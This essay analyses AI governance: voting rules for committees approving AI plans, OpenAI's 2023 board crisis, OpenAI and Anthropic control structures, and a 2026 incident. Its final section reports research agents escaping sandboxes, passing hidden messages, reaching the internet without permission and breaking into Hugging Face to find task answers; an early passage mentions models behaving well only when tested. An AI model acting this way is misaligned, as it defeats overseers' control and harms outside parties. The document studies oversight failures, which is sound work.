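The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that a majority can be more reliable than any of the people voting. His theorem covers questions with two possible answers, one of them correct, such as whether a defendant is guilty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that all voters have the same chance of being right, and that this chance is above one half. The second is that the votes are independent, so one person's mistake does not make another's more likely. If both hold, the majority is more likely to be right as the group grows, and in a huge group it is almost certain to be right.

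If each member is right 60% of the time, a majority of five is right 68% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. But if each member is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time, so adding people makes the decision worse. People who judge well in general can do worse than a coin toss on a confusing question. Reviewers might do so when judging an AI model that behaves well only when it detects a test.

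Weaker members can also make a group less accurate than its best member. An expert who is right 90% of the time would do better alone than in a majority vote with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, because the group would be right only 79% of the time. This is a fair argument for a single leader if the company knows who its best judge is.

### How many people should have to approve

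Condorcet's theorem treats all wrong answers as equally bad. An AI company may consider it much worse to approve a plan that should have been stopped (a false approval) than to block a safe one. The economists Sah and Stiglitz modelled the trade-off between these two errors in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988). In their model, a committee of *n* members accepts a project if at least *k* of them vote for it. Raising *k* reduces false approvals but also blocks more good projects.

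If each member independently approves with probability *p*, the binomial formula gives the chance that at least *k* of them approve:

P(at least k of n approve) = Σ C(n, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, adding the terms from j = k to j = n

Here C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose *j* people from *n*.

Suppose five reviewers at the invented company vote on whether the model may start AI research early. Each independently approves an unsafe plan with probability 0.2 and a safe one with probability 0.8. There are ten ways to choose three reviewers from five, so the chance that exactly three approve an unsafe plan is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8², or 5.12%. The chance is 0.64% for exactly four and 0.03% for all five, so a majority approves 5.8% of unsafe plans.

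| Approval needed from | Unsafe plans approved | Safe plans approved |
|---|---|---|
| One person deciding alone | 20% | 80% |
| Any one of five | 67.2% | 99.97% |
| Three of five | 5.8% | 94.2% |
| Four of five | 0.7% | 73.7% |
| All five | 0.03% | 32.8% |

A majority vote is more accurate than one person at judging both safe and unsafe plans. Requiring unanimity almost eliminates approvals of unsafe plans, but it also blocks two-thirds of the safe ones.

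The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Among 100 unsafe plans and 100 safe ones, requiring four of five votes for approval instead of three stops about five more unsafe plans and blocks about 20 more safe ones. That is worthwhile only if approving an unsafe plan is more than four times as harmful as blocking a safe one. Requiring all five votes stops less than one more unsafe plan and blocks another 41 safe ones, so a false approval must be more than 64 times as harmful. If only one plan in ten is unsafe, these ratios rise to 36 and 576. Preventing a wasted week of computing would not justify unanimity in either case, but preventing a model from escaping its developer's control might.

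Sah and Stiglitz also studied what they call a polyarchy, in which a project goes ahead as soon as any one of several units approves it. Executives create something similar when they take a rejected plan from one reviewer to the next until somebody agrees. Competing AI companies are also close to a polyarchy, because it takes only one of them to release a dangerous kind of model. If five companies each judged plans as well as one of these reviewers, at least one would approve an unsafe plan 67% of the time. If one of the companies switched to a majority vote of five reviewers, that figure would fall only to 61%, which supports the argument for rules that bind every developer.

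Plans can also go up a chain of officials, each reviewing only those that the one below has accepted. With the same reviewers, this produces the same errors as requiring unanimity, but with less work. An unsafe plan would get 1.25 reviews on average instead of five. But a safe plan has to wait for five reviews in sequence, while members of a committee can all review it at the same time. A company worried about a competitor might prefer the committee to save time, despite the extra work.

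The calculations assume that the voting rule does not change how people vote, though Sah and Stiglitz accept that it could. A reviewer who knows that four others will read the same file may read it less carefully, and five careless reviewers could do worse than one who expects to take the blame.

### When everyone reads the same report

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. A secret ballot stops reviewers from copying each other's votes, but they may still have read the same documents, trained in the same methods or heard the same persuasive briefing.

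In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) proved that enlarging such a jury makes it better at interpreting the evidence but cannot make it more reliable than the evidence itself. They give the example of an innocent person whose hair blows onto a crime scene and misleads every juror. Similarly, if you knew that a defendant was guilty and heard that the first ten jurors had voted to acquit, you would expect the eleventh to acquit too, because their shared evidence was probably misleading.

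Suppose that in 10% of unsafe cases the same misleading report persuades all five reviewers to approve, and that in the other 90% they vote independently, as before. A single reviewer would then approve 28% of unsafe plans, a majority of the five would approve 15.2%, and all five would approve 10.0%. Requiring unanimity would cut false approvals by a factor of less than three compared with relying on one reviewer, down from a factor of 625 when all votes were independent.

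Adding reviewers barely helps if they all read the same report. A majority of 15 such reviewers would approve 10.4% of unsafe plans, and adding more could not bring that below 10%. Five reviewers with separate evidence would do better, at 5.8%. In a group of five that must agree unanimously, having just one reviewer with separate evidence would cut the share of unsafe plans approved from 10.0% to 2.0%, as long as the other four did not persuade that reviewer to approve.

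A company that wants a reliable committee should spend money on separate tests before it adds members. Outside evaluators who design their own tests add much more information than five directors who read the same summary from an executive, who can mislead them all at once. Copies of one AI model would add little for the same reason. Publicity can also make members less independent, as when newer members of the Federal Reserve's committee stayed closer to the topics their colleagues discussed.

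### Students running an economy

Alan Blinder left his post as vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve believing that committees were slow to act. He and John Morgan, a fellow Princeton economist, tested the idea on students, and the results surprised them both. *Are Two Heads Better Than One?* (Blinder and Morgan, 2000) describes two experiments, each with 20 groups of five. Every student played both alone and in a group, so the experiments compared the same people in both arrangements.

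In the first experiment, a computer drew balls from an electronic urn that began half red and half blue. At some point the mix changed to 70% of one colour, and players had to say which colour it was. They could see more draws to be surer, but they lost points for waiting. Individuals chose the wrong colour 15.7% of the time and groups 10.7%.

In the second, players set interest rates for a simulated economy over 20 quarters, trying to keep unemployment near 5% and inflation near 2% while a hidden shock pushed the economy off course. Groups scored 88.3 out of 100 on average and individuals 85.3. The first change in interest rates went the wrong way in 9.5% of group games, compared with 15.7% of individual ones. Group scores also varied less, with a standard deviation of 4.7, compared with 10.1 for individuals.

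Groups needed no more information than individuals before they acted. They changed interest rates after 2.30 quarters and individuals after 2.45, a difference that could easily be chance. But Blinder and Morgan measured the delay in quarters of data. They did not time the urn game, although they were "quite certain" that groups took longer by the clock. A few extra minutes hardly matter when a company is deciding whether to train a model next month, but they could matter a great deal if its agents are breaking into another company's systems.

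Half of the group games required a majority and half required unanimity, but the scores were almost identical. In the urn game, once three or four students agreed, the others nearly always went along immediately. These results suggest that unanimity will reduce false approvals less than it does in Sah and Stiglitz's model, where each member judges alone, if members who hold a veto give in as soon as the others agree.

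In a follow-up, *Leadership in Groups*, the two economists found that groups of eight did only slightly better than groups of four. Groups with a designated leader did no better than groups without one.

*Committees Versus Individuals* (Lombardelli, Proudman and Talbot, 2005), a Bank of England study, reports a similar game played by 170 London School of Economics students in 34 committees of five. Each member entered an interest rate, and the computer used the middle one. Committees averaged 68 points and individuals 41. Practice explains some of that gap, because players improved during the evening, but they still averaged only 51 when they played alone again at the end. The scoring was harsher than at Princeton, so the sizes of the two gains are not comparable.

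Committees did better partly because they took the middle vote, which kept one person's extreme choice from wrecking the economy. Some individuals scored far below zero. Students also learned from seeing each other's votes. Discussion added no measurable benefit, as committees averaged 67 when they could discuss their decisions and 69 when they could not. Lombardelli and colleagues did not formally test speed, but they found that committees moved interest rates less sharply than individuals did.

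When members were judged by how they played alone at the end, the committees did no better than their best member but better than the other four. Lombardelli and colleagues point out that it may be very hard to tell in advance who the best decision-maker will be, which weakens part of the case for handing control to an expert.

The students had advantages that AI reviewers would lack. They all saw the same accurate figures, earned money for the same goal, and could learn from their scores over many rounds. People reviewing a frontier model may disagree about the goal, and they may not find out for years whether they were right. Some may also own shares that would rise if the group approved the model, a conflict of interest the students didn't have.

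Real groups can also fail in ways these games did not capture. Lombardelli and colleagues cite research on American foreign policy in which close-knit groups under a strong leader sometimes made decisions most members disagreed with, especially when time was short. A safety team at a company racing its competitors could easily be such a group.

### Powerful chief executives

If groups temper extreme judgements, companies run by one dominant person should have more extreme results, both good and bad. *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, 2005) looked for this pattern in 336 large American companies between 1992 and 1999. It used three signs of a chief executive's power: having founded the company, being the only executive on the board, and holding the other top titles, such as chairman and president.

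Share returns varied more at companies with powerful chief executives, and the evidence was strongest for founders. In industries that give managers a lot of freedom, all three signs of a chief executive's power were associated with more variable returns. AI is probably such an industry, and founders still run some of its largest companies.

Founders might simply be more likely to run companies in unstable industries. After further tests, Adams and colleagues concluded that the pattern was consistent with power causing the variation, but this does not prove it. They chose their companies from the 1998 Fortune 500, a list of the largest American firms by revenue. That list would have left out any company that a reckless chief executive had ruined by 1997, so the study may understate the damage such executives do.

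Variable results are not necessarily worse on average. *The Case for Powerful CEOs*, from the Tuck School of Business, describes research by Tuck professor Gordon Phillips, who found that powerful chief executives add significant value in competitive and rapidly changing markets. That could well apply to AI, but the value a leader adds to a company is a poor measure of safety.

### National leaders who died in office

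It is hard to measure how much a national leader matters, because leaders often lose power when the economy is doing badly. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000, since the state of the economy should not affect the timing of such deaths. They left out assassinations, which a crisis might provoke.

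For each death, they compared economic growth in the years before and after, and tested whether the change was unusually large for that country. The changes were larger than chance would explain. They estimated that a leader one standard deviation better, roughly the step from an average leader to one better than five in six, would raise growth by 1.5 percentage points a year. After a decade, the economy would be about 16% larger than under the average leader.

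The effect appeared in autocracies but not in democracies. Among autocrats, it seemed strongest for those with no parties or legislature to contest their rule. Constraints on democratic leaders are a natural explanation, but the test would also show no effect if successive democratic leaders were similar.

Good autocrats seem to do a lot of good, but they are hard to identify. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) estimated the contributions of individual national leaders to economic growth and found that few were statistically significant. If economists cannot usually identify good leaders from years of growth figures, a board choosing someone to control a powerful AI system has little hope of doing so beforehand.

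Countries are much less comparable to an AI company than other companies are. An autocrat commands an army and the courts, while a chief executive has to obey the law and can lose staff to a rival. A country's economic growth also depends on millions of decisions by people other than its leader. The 1.5-point estimate therefore has no equivalent for AI, but in both companies and countries, results varied more where one person faced fewer constraints.

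### Mistakes that nobody can undo

When one bad decision can cause permanent harm, good decisions elsewhere may not make up for it, so a way of directing AI that has more variable results can be worse even if its average result is just as good. For example, if a developer publishes the weights of a model that helps people make biological weapons, it cannot recall them, however good its later decisions are. The public cannot spread this risk the way an investor can by buying shares in 20 companies with bold founders and letting the successes pay for the failures.

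The danger also builds up over time. Suppose an organisation considers ten unsafe plans over several years, and approving any of them would cause permanent harm. A single reviewer with a 20% chance of approving each plan has only an 11% chance of stopping all ten. Five such reviewers, judging independently, have a 55% chance if approval requires a majority and a 99.7% chance if it must be unanimous. If each plan also has a 10% chance of coming with a shared report that misleads every reviewer into approving it, these chances fall to 4%, 19% and 35%, so even a committee that requires unanimity would probably approve at least one unsafe plan.

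Someone who thinks AI is already heading for disaster could reasonably prefer the more varied decisions of single leaders, because a determined leader might break away and stop while committees may keep doing what the rest of the industry does. But one company has more power to increase the danger than to reduce it. Its leader can release a dangerous model without anyone else's agreement, but if they halt the company's work, competitors may carry on.

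A strict approval rule also protects people only when doing nothing is safe, and once a model is running, doing nothing means letting it continue. If five reviewers each independently recognise a dangerous model 80% of the time, and all five must agree to halt it, it will keep running 67% of the time. That falls to 0.03% if any one of them can halt it. But if each reviewer also has a 20% chance of raising a false alarm, the second rule would stop a harmless model in 67% of reviews. That rate would be intolerable if every halt lasted for months, but it may be acceptable if the group can review a halt and restart the model within hours.

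The hypothetical company could therefore use different voting rules for different parts of its plan. A simple majority could be enough to let the model check old experiments for errors in a sandbox, because people can discard a bad answer. Letting the model shape its successor should require all five votes, with at least one reviewer relying on tests that the company did not design or run. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed safety board would make a similar distinction. But the outside evaluators will not finish their tests for two months, so the five reviewers would still be relying on the company's own evidence when they vote on Monday.

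## Whether the people in charge can be overruled or removed

Even if five reviewers voted against using the invented company's model for AI research, the executives could use it anyway. If executives ignore a decision, the last resort in most companies is for the board of directors to dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned as chief executive within five days.

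### Five days in November

OpenAI was then a non-profit that controlled a for-profit company. *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (Weiss, 2026) describes a structure in which the non-profit had undisputed control, investors and employees could earn only capped returns, and managers had to put safety before profit. Altman had helped design it, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*.

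Three directors had left earlier in 2023, leaving a board of six. Three of the remaining directors were co-founders: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three came from outside the company: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to dismiss Altman and remove Brockman from the board. They needed nobody else's consent. Brockman resigned from the company the same day.

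Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, temporarily took over. Investors pressed for Altman's return, and by Sunday he was negotiating at the company's offices. The directors instead appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI but had no seat on its board. It announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman, and OpenAI's staff understood that Microsoft would hire them too. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal.

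Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. The two new directors were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Altman regained his board seat in March 2024, after an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale.

### The directors' reasons and OpenAI's answer

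In its announcement, the board accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with the directors but gave no examples. Toner gave some in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. She also said that after she published a paper criticising OpenAI, he misled other directors to try to push her off the board.

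Sutskever gave his account in an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit. He had written a 52-page memo for the outside directors that accused Altman of a pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. He had considered dismissing Altman for at least a year, waiting until most of the board was not obviously friendly with him. Much of his evidence came from Murati, and he had not checked all of it with the other people involved. He said the episode had taught him the importance of first-hand knowledge.

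Altman said he disagreed very significantly with Toner's recollection. OpenAI said his ownership of the startup fund was a temporary legal arrangement and that he had no financial interest in it. Altman apologised for how he had dealt with a director he believed was harming the company, and said he should have shown more grace.

WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm found that a breakdown in trust had caused Altman's dismissal, not concern about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The review is the best evidence on OpenAI's side, but the company published only a summary, and the inquiry reported to the board that took over when Altman returned. The jury in Musk's lawsuit decided only that he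 had sued too late, so it did not settle who was right either.

### Legal power without support

Nobody successfully challenged the right of OpenAI's directors to dismiss Sam Altman, but the dismissal did not last because almost everyone whose help they needed refused it. The first interim chief executive they appointed wanted Altman back, and Microsoft could offer the staff jobs and computing power.

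Money was one reason for the staff's revolt. Investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Many employees also admired Altman, and nobody had told them what he was supposed to have done. Sutskever testified that he hadn't expected them to cheer Altman's removal, but hadn't expected them to feel strongly about it either. When executives warned that the company might collapse, Toner replied that this could be consistent with its mission. She had a point, because the charter put humanity before the business, but her reply was unlikely to win over people whose jobs were at risk.

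Toner later said the directors acted in secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine them if he found out. WilmerHale criticised them for acting without notifying key people, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. A leader who hears of a dismissal in advance can organise against it, but a sudden, unexplained dismissal looks arbitrary. The directors might have done better to suspend Altman during an inquiry, with a successor who had already agreed to stay.

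The staff who helped bring Altman back would have been just as able to rescue a chief executive who deserved dismissal, particularly one who had made them rich. A defender of the outcome could still say that they were a useful check on a board that had made a mistake, since they knew Altman's work far better than Toner or McCauley did.

TIME reports that two leaders of OpenAI's safety work quit in May 2024. One of them, Jan Leike, complained that the company now put attractive products ahead of safety, and he soon joined Anthropic. Altman replied that OpenAI had a lot more to do and was committed to doing it.

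### OpenAI after the 2025 restructuring

In late 2024 OpenAI announced plans to change its structure. Weiss recounts that critics called on the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene. Both officials supervise charities, and OpenAI needed to avoid a fight with either. In May 2025 it dropped its plan to end the non-profit's control, and the two attorneys general let a revised plan go ahead that October.

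The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. At the restructuring, the Foundation held about 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the rest. The restructuring also removed the old limits on investors' returns.

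Under the terms that Delaware's attorney general published, the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them, regardless of the size of its stake. On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. OpenAI also agreed to give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board, not the company's. It reviews how OpenAI develops and deploys models, and it can require extra safeguards or halt a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. Altman sat on the committee when OpenAI created it in May 2024 but left that September. In late 2025 its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was not a director of the company but could attend its board meetings.

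The terms explicitly allow the committee to halt a release, but not training or use inside the company. The committee might argue that its power to require safeguards covers both, but executives in a hurry could dispute that. At the invented company, where nobody is proposing to release the model yet, the dispute could easily last longer than the two months the evaluators need.

Another weakness is the Foundation's limited independence from the company. When the restructuring closed, most of the Foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so replacing that board would largely have meant dismissing themselves. Delaware's terms gave OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation directors, including the committee's chair, who were not also company directors, but two directors could only question the others' decisions, not outvote them.

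Paul Christiano, an experienced safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, joined OpenAI's overseers in September 2026. In 2023, TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* listed him as a member of the trust at Anthropic, OpenAI's rival.

### Anthropic's trust

While OpenAI's board was fighting to survive, Anthropic's investors and customers asked the company's top lawyer whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not, TIME reports. Gillian Hadfield, the legal scholar behind "regulatory markets", thought it could. She had talked to Anthropic while it was designing its structure.

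Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it has no non-profit parent. It created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes as an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company. The trustees hold a special share that lets them elect directors. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), they could at first elect one of the five directors, and this was to rise to three as time passed or Anthropic raised more money.

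Under Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus, the trust elects and can remove directors who together make up a majority of the board's authorised seats. Its share has no expiry date. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, names four trustees and one empty seat:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative;
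- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank;
- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security.

The trustees of Anthropic's trust are accomplished, but none made their name in AI safety. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety.

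The trustees cannot dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. NDTV Profit infers this from the powers in the prospectus, and an Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap the same in 2023. The trustees also may not manage the company day to day or set its strategy (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). To remove Amodei, they would need directors willing to vote him out, and might have to replace some who were not. This is slower than a direct vote. But if staff and investors pressured the directors into resigning, the trustees could appoint others who held the same view, which is an advantage over OpenAI's arrangement in 2023.

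The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's shows why it matters who controls the chief executive's job. The company had a separate board to guard its social mission, and it accused its owner, Unilever, of dismissing the chief executive for supporting the company's political activism. Fortune (2026) describes a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School that groups Ben & Jerry's with OpenAI and Anthropic. By Fortune's count, only these three have ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors in a for-profit business.

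The right to choose most of a board's directors may not secure a majority if a seat is left empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the company's board on 7 October, before it listed. The trust had four of the seven seats, but one of its directors had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others: Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela, the president; and an investors' representative. Amodei could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, as he presumably would in a vote on his own job. He therefore had the casting vote on other questions, such as whether to delay a model, even though the trust was meant to check him. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat.

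Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL. loops infers that the trust chose both. Narasimhan's long experience in a business where regulators can refuse a product is useful, but the committee would depend on others to explain a confusing result from a model.

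### Seven founders and one share

Anthropic's founders together own a company, Founder LLC, which holds a single share in Anthropic. That share carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters that go to shareholders, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. The percentage stays the same no matter how many new shares Anthropic sells.

Financial Express reports that each founder who remains in Founder LLC has one vote on how to use the share. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that any four of the seven can therefore direct it. Amodei can be outvoted, so he is not a single leader as Musk is at SpaceX, though he and his sister need only two of the other five founders to win. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's. For example, if the public voted 60 to 40 for a proposal, the share's votes would also split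 60 to 40, and the proposal would pass.

The share lapses once the number of founders in Founder LLC has been below three for 90 days. With three founders left, the share is still in force, and two of them could direct more than half the votes.

Each founder owns only about 2% of Anthropic, according to *‘Pledged to donate 80% of our wealth’* (Dina, 2026). Together they own about 14%. If each gave away 80% of those shares, as they have pledged to do with their wealth, they would keep less than 3% of the company and still control 50.1% of the vote. They would then have less reason to chase a higher share price, but would also bear little of the loss if they ran the business badly.

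Dina also reported that the founders' seats on the board would rise from two to three. On a board of seven, the four directors chosen by the trust could then outvote the founders only if all four seats were filled and all four directors voted together.

Once the founders' share is gone, ordinary shareholders will slowly gain influence, but the trust will keep its majority. KSL reports that the directors will serve three-year terms in three groups, so a hostile buyer could not replace them all at one meeting.

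### Who can overrule the trust

The trustees elect their own successors, and if nobody could change the trust, it would be as hard to correct as a founder with most of the votes. Anthropic therefore needed a way to overrule the trust, but has been slow to explain the details. Just before the prospectus came out, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, called the trust opaque and noted that its rules were undisclosed. At that time, loops found nothing in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation that would let shareholders override the trustees, and concluded that any such power must be in the unpublished trust agreement.

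Removing Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust required an 85% vote, according to a September 2026 report. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, an entry on Longterm Wiki, which uses AI to check its entries, gives the same figure for amending the trust's terms since November 2025. Both figures describe the rules before Anthropic went public. Under those rules, a few large investors could not have removed the trust without support from most of the other shareholders.

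According to thezvi, the listing also made it possible for the founders to overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Employees other than the founders receive special shares that carry votes only on certain matters. These are allotted almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares each employee has pledged to charity, and they expire when the founders' share does.

In 2023, OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to defeat the board. Anthropic's staff have votes, which are a more orderly way to settle such a dispute. But the trust exists to check the founders and their employees, who are likely to agree with each other when an outsider wants to delay a model they have spent a year building. Allotting votes according to charitable pledges may favour employees who care less about money, but it doesn't make them less loyal to the founders.

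### The two companies compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who can replace the directors | The OpenAI Foundation, which shares most of its own directors with the company | The trust, for a majority of seats; the founders' share normally decides the others |
| Who can dismiss the chief executive | The company's board | The company's board; the trust can only change who sits on it |
| Who can block a release | The Safety and Security Committee, even if OpenAI's thresholds allow the release; also the company's board | The company's board; the trust only through the directors it elects |
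| Who can change the rules | The Foundation and the company's board, after telling the attorneys general about significant changes | The founders, on most ordinary shareholder votes; the founders and employees together can overrule the trust |

OpenAI has given its overseers clearer authority to stop a release than Anthropic has. Its committee can halt a release by itself, which is a more practical way to delay a model by two months than dismissing the chief executive. OpenAI has also made commitments to public officials, who can sue to enforce them. Anthropic is subject to weaker outside enforcement. Under Delaware law, shareholders with at least $2 million of stock in a listed public benefit corporation can sue directors who neglect its public purpose, but the people its AI might harm cannot bring such a suit.

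Anthropic's trustees are not directors of the company they oversee, and they own none of it. That makes them better placed to replace a whole board that has lost its independence.

### Stewards or safeguards

Anthropic's founders describe themselves in the prospectus as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". They have a reasonable case. They left OpenAI over how to develop AI safely, and all seven are still together more than five years later. They understand the technology better than most investors, and a pension fund or hedge fund would probably be a worse judge of when to hold back a model. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts power spread among seven people with Musk's power over SpaceX.

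Toner's time on OpenAI's board led her to argue that safety cannot rest on trusting one person. In an essay for *The Economist* in May 2024, she and McCauley wrote that they had once thought OpenAI might be able to govern itself, but had concluded that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure to make a profit. They wanted governments to regulate the industry.

Toner has a stake in this argument, since she lost her board seat in the dispute. But her point does not depend on whether Altman lied. OpenAI's structure either let four people throw the company into chaos by mistake, if he was honest, or could not keep him out for a week, if he was not.

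Having seven founders answers part of Toner's objection, because the others can outvote one who becomes reckless, and any of them might speak up. But the seven have worked together for years, and two are brother and sister, so they may well all make the same mistake at once. Protos notes that public shareholders could not correct it however they voted. The trust answers Toner's objection better, provided its directors are willing to use their majority.

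### A real test of Anthropic's arrangement

Anthropic has now listed its shares, in what LaCroix's *Thinking About Anthropic's Governance Structure* calls the largest share offering of all time. LaCroix describes the company's governance as experimental, and the experiment has not yet shown whether the people in charge can be overruled or removed. Amodei's 14-day wait before Anthropic uses a new model for research doesn't show this, because he chose it himself as chief executive. The election of distinguished directors doesn't show it either, because the founders were happy to have them.

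A modest test would be for the trustees to elect a director whom the founders openly opposed, without the founders and employees using their votes to overrule the choice. A harder test would be for the board to hold back a profitable model against Amodei's advice, and to keep to that decision for weeks while a competitor took Anthropic's customers and the share price fell.

The hardest test would be whether Anthropic's board could dismiss the chief executive and keep him out, which OpenAI's board failed to do in November 2023. Anthropic is in some ways better prepared than OpenAI was. It had more than $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it would not need new investors immediately. But its employees could still leave for a rival. Google and Amazon have no ordinary votes, but they could still have influence because, according to thezvi, Anthropic plans to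 spend more than $100 billion on computing from each of them. Microsoft also had influence at OpenAI without a vote.

Anthropic could learn a good deal before any crisis by holding a rehearsal in which the directors choose an interim chief executive, decide what to tell the staff, and check who would carry out an order to halt a model. It could also publish the trust agreement so that outsiders know, before any dispute, how many votes it would take to overrule the trustees.

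## Whether overseers learn enough in time to act

Directors who can halt a model must still learn of a danger early enough for a halt to help. In late May 2026, OpenAI staff saw AI agents breaking the rules of their tests. The company did not work out what the agents had been doing until 20 July, and by then the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

### Eight weeks of warnings

OpenAI was training and testing several research models, partly to measure how well they could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the agents in sandboxes, with weaker safeguards than its customers' versions have. Many were supposed to work alone and offline, but according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they found ways to leave each other messages and get online. Some of their tasks may have been impossible, since no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 in the test. Agents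 that got stuck looked elsewhere for answers, and between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems to find them.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident records what staff knew at each stage:

| Date | What people at OpenAI knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July incident |
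| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to agents using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken over a shared service | They took it offline, rebuilt it and let the tests resume |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
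| 19 July | An alert at 12:03 UTC pointed to unusual activity | Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Investigators connected the agents to the break-in | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and the public a day later |

Somebody at OpenAI could probably have stopped the tests at any point. The on-call staff considered doing so in June, and the July responders shut down a whole service. But the leaders of the July response did not understand what the message board meant. They seem to have treated the problem as a flaw in one piece of software, and they fixed that flaw. The agents had a new message board the day after the tests resumed.

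Delay also caused harm on 19 July. Between the alert and the first stops, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool.

Restarting the tests on 7 July was as serious a decision as letting them continue on 27 June. Presumably it had been unclear who could make these decisions, since OpenAI promises in its technical report to "clarify decision rights" in such incidents, including who may pause the work, who tells affected outsiders and who approves a restart.

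The company's senior overseers were further from the evidence. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* involved the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee mainly in decisions about deployment. The model that did most of the damage was meant only for internal research, so the committee had little occasion to ask about it.

### A failure of the model or of the company

In September a panel of 40 experts, set up by the UN General Assembly, published its first brief on the incident. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the panel's finding that isolation, credential handling, monitoring and response had all failed at once. The panel was most concerned about misalignment, meaning that the agents pursued a goal their developers had not given them.

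Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the UN panel's account makes corporate misbehaviour look like a technical mystery. They think the panel should have paid more attention to oversight and to the company's liability. On the narrower question of who could have acted, their argument is better than the panel's, because people at OpenAI received two clear warnings before the break-in.

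In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, the panel also acknowledged the company's mistakes and called overlooked basic security the immediate lesson. Its greater worry was that more capable agents will be better at hiding what they do. The next overseers might then receive no warning like the one in May, even if their company passes warnings on well.

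### The pauses

OpenAI locked away the model's weights in July. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the models it planned to release next. Its largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a second reason for the slowdown: early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might have critically dangerous hacking abilities.

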